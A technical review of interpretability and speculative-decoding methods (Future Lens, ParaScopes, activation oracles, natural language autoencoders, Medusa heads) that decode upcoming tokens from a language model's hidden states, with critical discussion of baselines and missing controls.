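| 2 | 1 | 48.4 | 20.8 | 4.5 | 8.8 |
| 3 | 2 | 43.7 | 30.0 | 4.4 | 6.5 |
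| 4 | 3 | 46.9 | 36.5 | 3.9 | 5.7 |

Offset 1 is only a check that the method works. After a transplant at the last layer, the unembedding acts on the same vector as in the original run, whatever the prompt. That explains why the two prompts have the same score, but by this reasoning the score should be 100%, and Pal and colleagues do not explain why it is three points lower.

At offset 2 the learned prompt is right almost half the time, compared with 29.2% for the better linear probe. The fixed prompt reaches only 20.8%, about the same as the bigram table's 20.1%, a difference of seven of the 1,000 test tokens. Pal told The Cognitive Revolution that the other handwritten prompts she tried, some as short as a full stop or an opening bracket, worked no better.

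A score this low is surprising, because the second run has "New" in its input and GPT-J has surely learned that "York" often follows. Bau guesses that inserting a vector from another run usually disrupts the model's computation, much as sticking a probe into a brain at random would. If he is right, the low score is weak evidence of how much information the hidden state contains.

From offset 2 to offset 4, the learned prompt's accuracy rises from 43.7% to 46.9%, which could be chance in a test set of this size. The fixed prompt's rise from 20.8% to 36.5% is too large to be chance.

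### What the supplied tokens contribute

The hidden state is the same at every offset, so it can't explain why the fixed prompt improves at later ones. The number of supplied tokens, however, grows from one to three. Many continuations are possible after "New", but after "New York", "City" is a good guess even for a reader who has never seen the original text. Pal gives this explanation in the interview when the host, Nathan Labenz, asks why the fixed prompt improves, saying that the extra token gives the model a direction.

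From offset 2 to offset 4, the learned prompt's lead over the better linear probe grows from 19 points to 31, while its lead over the fixed prompt, which receives the same tokens, shrinks from 28 points to 10. This comparison also suggests that the supplied tokens contribute more to the predictions at later offsets, since that would produce both trends.

The fixed prompt's improvement may have other causes. Any disruption from the transplant may fade as more ordinary tokens follow it. The targets could also become easier with distance, because GPT-J generated them by always choosing its most probable token, and text produced this way tends to become predictable. But easier targets should also help the linear probes, and their accuracy falls at every step.

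At offset 2, the supplied token gives the decoder little new information, because it is always GPT-J's top prediction, which the hidden-state probe can recover almost every time. Supplying the token still helps, because it passes through all 28 layers as ordinary input, and those layers can use what GPT-J has learned about what follows "New". At offsets 3 and 4, the decoder receives tokens that the probes mostly failed to recover from the state.

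The comparison between the learned prompt and the linear probes therefore changes several things at once:

| Decoder | Hidden state | Correct tokens in between | Computation on the state | Trained numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state probe | yes | no | one matrix, then the unembedding | 17 million |
| Vocabulary probe | yes | no | one matrix | 206 million |
| Fixed prompt | yes | yes | GPT-J's remaining layers | none |
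| Learned prompt | yes | yes | GPT-J's remaining layers | 40,960 |
| Bigram table | no | yes, apparently | none | none (counts of token pairs) |

The learned prompt could still get most of its answers from the supplied tokens, despite its small size. Unlike a linear probe, ten vectors can't store a table of token pairs, but GPT-J has already learned which tokens follow which, so the prompt only has to get the model to use that knowledge.

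The fixed prompt also receives the supplied token, so the learned prompt's 28-point lead at offset 2 must come from training. Training may have made the prompt better at extracting information about the second token from the hidden state. It may also have reduced the disruption from the transplant, or led GPT-J to continue "New" as it would in a typical document from the Pile. Only the first effect would be evidence that the hidden state contains information about "York".

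### The missing control

A direct test would keep the learned prompt and the supplied tokens but remove the relevant hidden state. Pal and colleagues report no such control. The closest is their bigram table, but they don't state which token it looks up. Pal's remarks in the interview suggest it is the token just before the target. She says the corresponding baselines for offsets 3 and 4 would have been tables of three-token and four-token sequences, which were too large to compute. Those lengths are consistent with a table that looks up exactly the tokens the conditional decoder receives.

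If so, the bigram table is a suitable but weak comparison for the learned prompt at offset 2. The table gives only the most common successor of one token, while GPT-J can also use the prompt and has learned from far more text. Measuring how well GPT-J does with only "New" and a good prompt would require running it on that input.

There are several ways to do that:

- **A blank state.** One could transplant an average of many hidden states, which says nothing about the particular text, and train a new soft prompt for this condition. Its accuracy would show how far the supplied tokens and the prompt get without the state. Retraining matters, because a prompt trained with real states might fail on a blank one simply because the input is unfamiliar.
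- **A state from another text.** One could transplant a randomly chosen state and still supply "New". This needs no training, but it could make the hidden state look more useful than it is. A state from a text about cooking might push the model away from "York", and the score would then fall below what the tokens alone allow.
- **A state with the same next token.** One could take one state from a text that continues with "New York" and another from a text that continues with "New Zealand", and supply "New" in both cases. The prompt and the token are then identical, so if the model answers "York" in one run and "Zealand" in the other, the difference must come from the state.

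If the blank state scored 45% at offset 2, the real state's 48.4% would be about three points higher, and the learned prompt's accuracy would mostly reflect how well GPT-J continues a single word. If the blank state scored 20%, more than half of the 48.4% would depend on the hidden state. Running the same test at offsets 3 and 4 would show whether the state's contribution shrinks with distance while the total accuracy stays level.

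The paper's experiments appear to include a version of the blank state. After a transplant at layer 28, no layer remains in which a later position could attend to the transplanted vector. The unembedding turns that vector into the prediction at offset 1, and the vector affects nothing later. The accuracy at offset 2 with the layer-28 prompt should therefore show what GPT-J can do with only ten trained vectors and the word "New".

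Pal and colleagues plot accuracy for every layer but give exact figures only for the best ones, and they don't treat the last layer as a control. In the interview, Labenz says the learned prompt's accuracy rises until the middle layers and then declines. The supplied token is the same at every layer, so the drop suggests the hidden state contributes something at layer 14, where accuracy peaks. This reading assumes the experiment followed the equations exactly, and the unexplained 97% at offset 1 is a reason for some caution.

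### Token types, names and confidence

Pal and colleagues grouped the results at layer 14 and offset 2 by the last token of the original text, the token whose hidden state they transplanted. The categories overlap, and the accuracies are in percent.

| Last token of the text | Test positions | Hidden-state probe | Fixed prompt | Learned prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowercase, no space before it | 120 | 25.2 | 9.2 | 32.5 |
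| Lowercase, after a space | 420 | 20.8 | 19.2 | 51.9 |
| Uppercase, no space before it | 24 | 26.3 | 0.0 | 23.3 |
| Uppercase, after a space | 19 | 26.3 | 10.5 | 31.6 |
| Shorter than 4 characters | 578 | 24.9 | 21.8 | 46.9 |
| 4 characters or longer | 422 | 24.4 | 18.0 | 52.1 |
| Punctuation | 157 | 28.7 | 16.6 | 47.8 |
| Numerals | 24 | 16.7 | 20.8 | 33.3 |

The learned prompt outperforms the hidden-state probe most, by 31 points, after lowercase tokens that follow a space, which are usually whole words or the beginnings of words. It leads by only 7 points after lowercase tokens without a space, which usually continue a word. Pal and colleagues suggest that a linear map can't easily extract the information needed to complete long words, but that GPT-J's own layers can.

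The supplied token could produce the same pattern. If the text stops at the first piece of a long word, the decoder receives the second piece and has to predict the third. GPT-J has learned how words are spelled, so the second piece alone may be enough to predict the third. A blank-state control for each category would separate the two explanations.

Pal and colleagues state that the learned prompt beats the linear model in every category, but in their own figures it scores below both linear probes after uppercase tokens without a space. This exception matters little because the category has only 24 positions. The category's figures of 23.3% and 26.3% also look like misprints, since neither corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 24.

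The learned prompt was less accurate on names of several tokens, such as "New York City", than it was overall. Its accuracy on these names was 44%, 42% and 37% at offsets 2, 3 and 4, compared with 48.4%, 43.7% and 46.9% overall. Names might have been especially easy to decode, since a name works almost like a single word and a hidden state could contain the whole of it. Pal and colleagues conclude that information about later tokens is widespread and not confined to names.

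That conclusion is plausible but hard to confirm from totals like these. Names may be harder than average to guess from the supplied tokens, since many surnames can follow a first name. If so, the total for names could be slightly lower even if the hidden state contributes more to names than to other text. Unlike the overall scores, the accuracy for names falls with each step, and the drop is largest at offset 4.

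GPT-J's confidence in its next token made a much bigger difference:

| GPT-J's confidence | Learned prompt's accuracy at offset 2 |
|---|---|
| below 30% | 26% |
| 30–60% | 57% |
| 60–90% | 77% |
| above 90% | 95% |

Offsets 3 and 4 show the same trend. Confidence can be measured without knowing the right answer, so Pal and colleagues propose using it to judge when to trust the decoded tokens. This is sound advice for users of the tool but weaker evidence about the hidden state, because GPT-J is most confident inside familiar phrases and half-finished words, where the supplied token often determines what comes next.

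### The Future Lens display

Pal and colleagues used the learned prompt to build a viewer, also called Future Lens. It shows a grid with one column for each token of the user's text and one row for each layer. Each cell contains the four tokens decoded from one hidden state, and a darker shade means the model gave those tokens a higher average probability.

Their example is the text "Marty McFly from", which GPT-J splits into "Mart", "y", "Mc", "Fly" and "from". Marty McFly is the hero of the film *Back to the Future*. Pal and colleagues print the whole grid, and the column for "from" includes these cells:

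| Layer | Decoded from the state at "from" |
|---|---|
| 5 | Oklahoma first time I |
| 7 | Australia movie. |
| 13 | Boston movie "Back |
| 17 | movie Back to the |
| 24 | 1989 to the Future |
| 25 | Back to the Future |
| 28 | Back future. |

In the lower layers, most cells begin with a place, which is a sensible guess after "from". Around layers 6 and 7, the later tokens begin to mention books and films, and by layer 13 the title begins to appear. At layer 25, the cell contains the complete title. The logit lens would show only the first token of each cell, so at layer 7 it would not reveal that the state is related to a film.

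The cell at layer 24 provides the clearest evidence. The first decoded token is "1989", and nothing about that year suggests "to the Future" as a continuation. The prompt is the same in every cell, so the phrase must have come from the transplanted state. In at least this case, then, a hidden state contributed to tokens beyond the next one. However, the phrase comes from a famous title, and the authors picked the example.

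At layer 28, the first tokens are right in most columns, but the later tokens are generic. For instance, the state at "y" yields "Mc and I'm" where the text continues with "McFly". A state transplanted after the last layer can't influence later tokens, which could explain this, but several earlier layers also give "Mc and I'm".

A cell can contain text that GPT-J has already read as well as predictions of later text. In the column for "Fly", most of the rows from layer 10 to layer 24 contain "Marty McFly", the name that GPT-J has just read. The learned prompt seems to make the model write out whatever the state is about, whether it comes earlier or later in the text. "Back to the Future" could therefore be a topic that GPT-J associates with the name rather than a prediction that the title comes next.

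The viewer also works under harder conditions than the accuracy tests, because it is not given the correct tokens. Its purpose is to show what the state yields unaided. *Anticipating Subsequent Tokens from a Single Hidden State* (Pal, Sun and colleagues, 2023), the project's web page, describes the decoding as using only the information within the one state. Each token after the first therefore depends on the model's own earlier guesses, and a wrong guess can lead to errors in the tokens that follow.

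The published accuracies limit how often all four tokens in a cell can match GPT-J's actual continuation. To get all four right unaided, the model must predict each token correctly when given the correct tokens before it. The share of fully correct cells therefore can't exceed the lowest accuracy in the table, 43.7%. If successes at the four offsets were independent, the share would be 0.97 × 0.484 × 0.437 × 0.469, or about 10%. Pal and colleagues don't report the actual share, but it is likely to be higher than 10% because successes probably cluster in easy passages.

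Another difference is that the viewer uses a single soft prompt for all layers. Pal says in the interview that they chose the one that had worked best. Most cells therefore use a prompt trained for a different layer, so nonsense in a cell may come from a poor fit between prompt and layer.

### Limits that the authors state

Pal and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They tested one model, GPT-J-6B, mostly on English text, with far fewer examples than GPT-J was trained on. They stopped at offset 4 and would like to know how much further ahead tokens can be decoded from a single state. They had no published method to compare with because no earlier work had tried to decode tokens at this distance. For further baselines, they suggest recurrent networks, which process text one token at a time, and non-autoregressive generators, which produce several at once.

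When asked in the Cognitive Revolution interview, Pal did not remember whether the group had tried the transplant with no prompt at all, though she expected it to perform like a fixed prompt. That experiment would still have used the real hidden state, so it would not have been the missing control. Labenz suggested that larger models might score higher because their middle layers represent meaning more richly. Pal was inclined to agree, but Bau said they did not know and that more experiments were needed.

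## Decoders that write out a longer stretch of upcoming text

The Future Lens viewer shows four tokens for each hidden state. Some later decoders write a phrase or a whole paragraph, which is harder to score because a hundred-token paragraph has no single right answer. A model that samples its words would phrase the same content differently on a second run. Researchers therefore measure how similar the decoded text is to the real text, or ask questions about it. These results can't be converted into an accuracy at a fixed offset.

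### Reading the next paragraph at a paragraph break

*Extracting Paragraphs from LLM Token Activations* (Pochinkov, Benoit and colleagues) transplanted the state at a double line break and found that it carried over information about the paragraph that followed. *ParaScopes* (Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues, 2025) developed this into two decoders and tested them on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small chat model with 28 layers.

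Their test paragraphs came from up to a million responses that the model itself wrote to varied prompts. An earlier post on *ParaScopes* explains that they used the model's own text because the model was then fairly likely to write the paragraph in question, which existing text would not guarantee.

The first decoder, Continuation ParaScope, needs no training. It runs the model on a prompt that contains only a start-of-text marker and a double line break. It overwrites the states at the break in every layer with those saved from the original text, then lets the model write up to 128 tokens. Overwriting every layer prevents the placeholder contamination that is possible in Future Lens.

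However, as in Future Lens, overwriting the last layer supplies the first token directly, so only the second and later tokens are a test of what the states contain about later text.

The second decoder, TAE ParaScope, uses a text autoencoder called SONAR. This is a separately trained pair of networks, an encoder that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and a decoder that writes the passage out again. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a linear map to predict the SONAR vector of the coming paragraph, which SONAR's decoder then turns into text:

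$$\hat{e} = W r, \qquad \text{decoded paragraph} = D_{\text{SONAR}}(\hat{e})$$

Here $r$ contains the vectors that the attention and feed-forward steps of the last 12 layers add at the break. There are 24 vectors of 3,072 numbers each, so $W$ has about 75 million weights. The training set had 100,000 examples. A probe with a nonlinear step did not do noticeably better.

Both decoders read many layers at one position, so they receive more than one hidden state. The linear map receives none of the paragraph's tokens. The continuation method receives its own earlier predictions rather than the correct tokens, so its task is harder than the one in Future Lens's accuracy tests.

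### How much five real tokens are worth

One score is the cosine similarity between embedding vectors of the decoded and real paragraphs. It is 1 if the vectors point the same way. GPT-4o-mini also graded each pair on a rubric. A 2 for subject means the two paragraphs are about related fields, such as history and archaeology, and a 2 for details means they share details, with some supporting facts.

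Pochinkov and colleagues also scored several other texts for comparison. The lowest reference point is what the model writes after the blank prompt. They also scored what it writes when that prompt includes the first five or ten tokens of the real paragraph. The upper reference points are the paragraph the model writes with all the preceding text available, and the real paragraph after SONAR has encoded and decoded it.

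| Text compared with the real paragraph | Cosine similarity | Subject grade of 2 or more | Details grade of 2 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank prompt | 0.20 | 4% | not stated |
| Blank prompt and 5 real tokens | 0.50 | not stated | 17% |
| Blank prompt and 10 real tokens | not stated | 51% | not stated |
| Continuation ParaScope | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
| TAE ParaScope | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Rewritten with the full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |
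| Real paragraph passed through SONAR | 0.94 | not stated | not stated |

Pochinkov and colleagues summarise the result as information equivalent to five or more tokens of future context. This means that the decoded paragraph resembles the real one about as much as a paragraph written from only five real tokens does, not that the token at offset 5 can be decoded. Five tokens can contain very little information. One of their randomly selected examples begins "In conclusion, the concept of meritocracy", and the first five tokens end before the topic, meritocracy. The continuation method reproduced "In conclusion, the concept of" and continued with text about nothingness. The linear map's output was worded differently but was closer in subject, mentioning pluralism, responsibility and inclusiveness.

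The number of real tokens each method matches also depends on the measure. With a different embedding model, the continuation method scored 0.33, well below the 0.44 for five real tokens. The linear map scored higher than ten real tokens on subject but far lower than five on details.

In another example, the real paragraph described the 2015 CDI Poetry Conference in Toronto, but the linear map's output described a "CDF International Conference on Poetry 2019" in Cologne. Somewhere between the map and SONAR's decoder, a vague signal about a poetry conference became a specific, false sentence. The continuation method wrote a template with blanks for the year, the place and the field, so the reader can at least see what is missing.

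A high score for subject may require little information about the future. A document about migraines will probably have another paragraph about migraines, so a state that encodes only the current topic would easily beat the blank prompt. A stricter baseline would be a different paragraph from the same document.

Pochinkov and colleagues ran a related experiment on a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, using 20 pairs of paragraphs in which the topic changes at the break. They applied the continuation method to each token near the break and compared the output with the second paragraph. The average similarity was 0.12 before the break, 0.48 at the break and 0.65 after it, so the states at the break carry information about the new topic.

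They also replaced an ordinary token with a double line break. When the replaced token was five positions before the real break, the similarity was 0.45. The model seems able to bring up the next topic early when a break is inserted, perhaps by attending to the prompt, which named both topics.

The results were weaker for whole documents. Pochinkov and colleagues trained a similar map to predict an outline of the full response from the hidden state at the newline after the user's prompt. The subject matched at least moderately in 54% of cases, but only 24% shared even minimal details. The prompts named a title and some topics, so they already contained most of the information needed to match the subject. In one case, the map produced an outline about "small-scale dinosaurs" from a state that preceded an article on *Homo floresiensis*, a small extinct human species.

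### Training a language model to read hidden states

SONAR's decoder and the blank-prompt model both write fluent text without any training in reading hidden states. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained language models for that purpose. An activation oracle is a copy of the model under study, usually with a small set of added weights, that answers questions in plain language about hidden states (also called activations). The researcher gives it a row of placeholder tokens and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the method adds a saved state $v$ to the vector $h$ at each placeholder:

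$$h' = h + \lVert h \rVert \, \frac{v}{\lVert v \rVert}$$

The scaling gives the added state the same length as the vector already there, whichever layer the state came from. Karvonen and colleagues first tried replacing the vector, but the vectors at the placeholders then grew by a factor of up to 100,000 during training.

In about 600,000 of the million training examples, the oracle learns to predict nearby text. It receives states from a passage of web text or conversation, taken from a single position in half of these examples and from several consecutive positions in the rest. It must then write out the tokens that come next or, in the other half of the examples, those that came before. The paper gives the maximum length as 20 tokens in the main text but 50 in the appendix. The remaining examples are yes-or-no questions about a text and questions about a chat model's hidden instructions.

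Karvonen and colleagues do not report how accurately the oracle predicts upcoming text. They measured whether training on text prediction made it better at other tasks, such as naming a secret word that a model had learned to conceal. With the total held at 400,000 examples, using 60% of them for text prediction improved most scores for an oracle built on Qwen3-8B. This training evidently helps the oracle read states, but the benefit could come from the half of the task that involves predicting earlier text. The version for Claude Haiku 3.5 was trained only on earlier text.

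*Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025) trains a system mainly to predict upcoming text. The system reads the states at 16 consecutive positions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and reduces each one to 16 active entries from a learned dictionary of 32,768 concepts. A second copy of the model predicts the next 16 tokens from these concepts. It also receives the correct tokens before the one it is predicting, so it is a conditional decoder with teacher forcing.

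Huang and colleagues report that the prediction loss falls steadily during training, which they take as a sign that the concepts carry more and more useful information. But the copy that does the predicting also trains on web text, so part of the fall could come from the copy getting better at predicting such text in general. Training another copy without the concepts would show how much of the fall comes from this.

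Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, also warn that the oracle may only be fitting surface statistics, even though they found that the loss on this task falls very reliably with more training. They suspected that web text was a poor target, because an oracle can continue someone else's writing by knowing the earlier words, without learning much about the model's own processing. Replacing web text with reasoning the model had written itself raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.274, where zero is chance.

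Asking about the content of upcoming text instead of its wording produced a larger gain, to 0.310. Another language model split a piece of the target model's reasoning in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from the target model's hidden states on that part.

In one of their tests, the original oracle had to explain why a model was about to abandon its current line of reasoning. It scored 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last hidden state and 2.10 when given the last 50. The second score was higher than that of Qwen3-8B answering the same question with the full text. Bauer and colleagues suggest that the single-state score was poor because the relevant information is spread over tens of tokens.

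### Text that the reader supplies itself

A decoder that is itself a full language model can extract information from a hidden state that no linear map could, and can express it in sentences. But it can also infer the answer instead of reading it from the state. Suppose a hidden state contains enough information to recover the words "Madison Square Garden is located in". The decoder could recover them, continue the sentence as any language model would, and report "New York City", even if the state contained no information about "York". Researchers call this text inversion.

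Write $c$ for the earlier text and $y$ for its continuation. Because the model computes $h$ from $c$ alone, the best possible reader's prediction splits exactly into two parts:

$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_c p(y \mid c)\; p(c \mid h)$$

The oracle can draw on both its knowledge of how texts continue, which it has because it is a copy of the model, and what the state reveals about the earlier text. If the state fully identified the earlier text, a good enough decoder could predict the continuation as well as the model can, even if the model had not yet computed anything about it. The multilayer probes discussed earlier have the same problem to a lesser degree.

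*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that text inversion explains many apparent successes of the publicly released Qwen3 oracles, and that their answers were often too vague to check. A related post, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes a test in which an oracle was asked about censored facts that the underlying Qwen model already knew. The oracle answered more readily when it was given no hidden states.

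Bauer and colleagues tried a kind of control missing from Future Lens. They trained a model on the same task but gave it the earlier text instead of the hidden states, and it performed about as well. They ran this only once, early in the project, and don't regard it as strong evidence. If the result held up, an oracle could still show what a particular state contains, but someone who wanted to predict what a model would do next could use the text instead.

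In one of several controls, Karvonen and colleagues had the oracle predict only tokens outside the positions that supply the states, so it couldn't simply copy those tokens out. It could still recover the earlier text and continue it. They also compared the oracles with untrained copies of the same models.

Their most convincing control uses facts absent from the oracle's training data. They fine-tuned models on invented biographies of 100 people, then gave each model only a person's name. An oracle trained on the original model had to read the person's favourite food, sport and so on from the fine-tuned model's states. The open models' oracles got about 14% right, compared with about 5% for untrained copies. One could test the decoding of upcoming text in the same way, by fine-tuning a model to output invented phrases after certain names and reading its states with an oracle that was not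 trained on those phrases.

Bauer and colleagues' benchmark includes a different check, which tests whether the oracle's answers change meaningfully when the states come from identical tokens in different contexts. An oracle would fail if it recovered only the local words, but it could pass by recovering the wider context and reasoning from it.

A decoder that answers questions about a hidden state can guess the answer from the question. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses no question. One language model writes a description of a single hidden state, and another tries to reconstruct the state from the description. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and never requires the description to include upcoming text.

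Claude Opus 4.6 was given the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and ended the second line with "rabbit". The decoder's description of the hidden state at the line break repeatedly mentioned a rabbit, but it also quoted lines that were not in the prompt. Because "carrot" strongly hints at "rabbit", a decoder that recovered the first line could have guessed the rabbit from it.

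To test whether the state mattered, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's state at the line break. When they added it at a high enough strength, the change succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. Adding the difference therefore influences a word several tokens later, though they acknowledge it may simply make the model more likely to write "mouse".

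## Medusa heads: independent predictions from the final hidden state

Draft heads use the same kind of hidden state as the decoders described so far, but engineers train them to speed up generation. Each head drafts a token for the full model to check. Medusa's heads are among the simplest, and when the underlying model is frozen, they closely resemble the vocabulary probe that Pal and colleagues used.

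### Why checking several tokens costs little more than producing one

A language model normally generates one token per run, and in every run the processor has to fetch all the model's weights from memory. At two bytes per weight, a model with seven billion weights takes up 14 gigabytes. The memory of an NVIDIA A100, a common data-centre chip, delivers 1,935 gigabytes per second, so fetching the weights takes about 7 milliseconds. Computing one token takes about 14 billion operations, which the chip can do in less than 0.05 milliseconds at its peak rate of 312 trillion per second. The processor therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for weights.

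Once the chip has loaded the weights, it can apply them to many tokens in little extra time. Measurements by Cai and colleagues on the feed-forward layers of a 33-billion-parameter Llama model imply that processing 64 tokens takes about 5% longer than processing one. Ordinary generation can't use this spare capacity, because the model needs each token as input before it can compute the next.

Speculative decoding uses the spare capacity to check, in one pass, several guesses that take little compute to make. In *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2023) observe that some tokens are much easier to predict than others. In a translation from Hebrew that reads "The president was Barack Obama", some tokens require knowing Hebrew, while others follow from the previous token.

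Suppose the text ends in "New" and a drafter that uses little compute predicts "York", "City" and "and" as the next three tokens. The full model runs once on the text with these tokens appended and computes its own prediction at each position. If it predicts "York", "City" and then a comma, the system keeps the first two drafted tokens, replaces "and" with the comma, and discards any drafted tokens after that. This single pass produces three tokens, the same ones the full model would have generated alone.

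When the model samples its tokens instead of always taking the most probable one, the check needs a different rule. *Faster LLM Inference via Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) states the standard one. If the drafter gives its proposal a probability $q$ and the full model gives it $p$, the system accepts the proposal with probability $\min(1, p/q)$. After a rejection, it draws a replacement from the tokens to which the drafter gave a lower probability than the full model did.

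Suppose the drafter proposes "New" with probability 0.8 and "Los" with probability 0.2, while the full model's probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4. The system always accepts "Los" and accepts "New" with probability 0.75, so "New" appears with probability 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6. It replaces every rejected "New" with "Los", which brings "Los" up to 0.4. The output follows the full model's probabilities exactly even when the drafter is poor, because a poor drafter only slows the process.

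The drafter can be a separate, smaller model. In *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*, Chen, Jumper and colleagues (2023) paired Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, with a drafter of 4 billion parameters and 8 layers. A separate drafter computes its own hidden states, so its success is not evidence about the large model's hidden states. Draft heads instead take the large model's hidden states as input.

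### Blockwise parallel decoding

Adding heads to a model is an older idea than the term "speculative decoding". Stern, Shazeer and Uszkoreit (2018), in *Blockwise Parallel Decoding for Deep Autoregressive Models*, added a feed-forward layer on top of a transformer to predict the next several tokens from its last hidden state. *A Survey on Efficient Inference for Large Language Models* (2024) calls their method the first attempt at speculative decoding.

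In their illustration, the heads propose "in", "the" and "bus". The checking pass shows that the model predicts "car" after "in the", so the system keeps only the first two tokens. This pass also computes a hidden state at every proposed position, so the heads can draft the next block from the state at the last accepted one. Each round therefore needs one pass instead of two.

Stern and colleagues trained some heads on frozen models and others together with the model, on English-to-German translation and on enlarging small images. (The image model outputs colour intensities from 0 to 255, one at a time.) They reported the average number of tokens that each pass added. With a single extra head, every pass adds either one token or two, so the amount above one is the share of passes in which that head's guess matched the model's choice. Their figures thus contain an accuracy for offset 2, although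 they did not present it as one:

| Task | Model weights | Tokens per pass, one extra head | Implied accuracy at offset 2 | Best result with up to nine extra heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | frozen | 1.51 | 51% | 1.76 |
| Translation | trained with the heads | 1.78 | 78% | 3.01 |
| Images | frozen | 1.07 | 7% | 1.10 |
| Images | trained with the heads | 1.59 | 59% | 2.23 |

In translation, the frozen model's last hidden state was enough to predict the second token about half the time. Further heads added only another quarter of a token per pass. Training the whole model greatly improved the results on both tasks, although translation quality fell as the number of heads grew.

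### One Medusa head

Cai and colleagues applied the same idea to chat models. Their $j$-th head predicts the token at offset $j+1$ from the last-layer state $h_t$ (written $h_t^L$ earlier):

$$\hat{p}_{t+j+1} = \mathrm{softmax}\left(W_2^{(j)}\left(\mathrm{SiLU}(W_1^{(j)} h_t) + h_t\right)\right)$$

The matrix $W_1$ turns the hidden state into a vector of the same length. SiLU replaces each number $x$ in that vector with $x/(1+e^{-x})$, which makes the head nonlinear. The head then adds back the original hidden state (a residual connection), and $W_2$ turns the sum into one score per vocabulary token.

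Training starts with $W_1$ at zero and $W_2$ as a copy of the model's unembedding. Since SiLU of zero is zero, the new head initially computes $U h_t$, the ordinary prediction for the next token. Training then shifts the head's prediction from the next token to the token at its own offset. If $W_1$ stayed at zero, the head would be a vocabulary probe on the last layer, so a well-trained Medusa head should do at least as well as such a probe. Because it starts from a copied unembedding, the head also doesn't have to learn every vocabulary token from scratch, unlike Pal and colleagues' vocabulary probe.

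For Vicuna-7B, an open chat model with hidden states of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, each head has about 148 million weights. Cai and colleagues trained five heads, which together have about 740 million weights, more than a tenth as many as the model itself.

The heads learn from real text. For each position, the loss adds up the negative log-probabilities that the heads give to the tokens that actually follow:

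$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{j=1}^{5} 0.8^j \log \hat{p}_{t+j+1}(x_{t+j+1})$$

The loss weights shrink from 0.8 for the first head to 0.33 for the fifth. Cai and colleagues added them because more distant tokens are harder to predict, which gives the later heads larger losses. When the model is frozen, the heads share no trainable parameters, so the loss weights can't change the best solution for any one head. They matter more when the heads and the model train together, because all the losses then affect the same parameters.

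Cai and colleagues trained heads for a frozen Vicuna-7B in about five hours on one A100. They used 60,000 samples from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that Vicuna-7B had also been trained on. Even at 200 tokens per sample, that would be 12 million positions, 120 times as many as Pal and colleagues used for each probe. For models whose training data is not available, they had the model write replies to public prompts and trained the heads on those replies.

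### A tree of candidates

Because the heads are marginal decoders, their guesses can be inconsistent with each other, as in the earlier "New Angeles" example. The first head doesn't receive the model's own next token, although the model has already chosen it by then. If this head ranks "York" above "Angeles", a draft that uses only its top guess fails whenever the model picks "Los".

*Exploring and Improving Drafts in Blockwise Parallel Decoding* (2024) shows how common such mismatches are in a 1.5-billion-parameter model with nine heads. Depending on the task, between 20% and 75% of neighbouring drafted tokens were identical. In one example, a question about the best soccer player, the drafts combine "Lionel" with "Ronaldo" and later repeat "best" three times. The repetition probably arises when a word is likely to appear soon but its exact position is uncertain, so several heads choose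 it at once. (The heads and the model trained together, so these are not readings of an ordinary model's hidden states.)

Medusa reduces the problem by taking several guesses from each head. If the system uses the top two guesses of the first head and the top three of the second, it can form 2 × 3 = 6 continuations, arranged as a tree with two branches at the first level and three below each. The tree has eight drafted tokens in total. An attention mask lets each token attend only to the tokens before it on its own branch, so one pass of the full model can check the whole tree. In the city example, two guesses are enough because the tree contains both "York" and "Angeles" after "Los", and the check keeps "Angeles".

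Many of the combinations in a full tree are unlikely to be right. Cai and colleagues measured how often each head's first, second and later guesses were correct on a sample of text, then built the tree one token at a time, always adding the token with the highest estimated chance of acceptance. They estimated this chance by multiplying the accuracies along the token's branch. Suppose the first head's top guess is right 60% of the time and its second guess 12%, while the second head's top guess is right 45% of the time. The two top guesses together have a 0.6 × 0.45 = 27% chance of being right, so the second head's top guess is added before the first head's second guess, which has only a 12% chance.

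A 64-token tree built this way yielded more tokens per pass than untrimmed 256-token trees. The multiplication assumes that the heads' successes are independent, which makes trees easier to build but is unlikely to be true.

### What the heads reveal about a hidden state

Of Medusa's two versions, only Medusa-1 provides evidence about the hidden states of an ordinary language model. It keeps the model frozen, so each head reads a single unchanged state, and the head's accuracy is a lower bound on how well that state predicts the later token.

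Medusa-2 trains the model along with the heads. This training pushes the model to make later tokens easier to read from $h_t$, so the heads' accuracy describes a vector that the original model never computed. To protect the quality of the model's text, Cai and colleagues kept the usual next-token loss, trained the heads alone at first, and used a learning rate for the heads four times that of the model. A model trained without these steps scored 5.9 out of 10 for quality, compared with 6.2 for both the original and Medusa-2. These steps preserve the quality of the text but not the hidden states, and the effect on accuracy can be large. In Stern and colleagues' translation experiments, joint training raised the implied accuracy at offset 2 from 51% to 78%.

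In a September 2023 blog post on the frozen version, Cai and colleagues report that the first head's top guess for the token at offset 2 was right about 60% of the time on the Vicuna models they tested. The right token was among the head's top five guesses over 80% of the time. They give no corresponding figures for the later heads.

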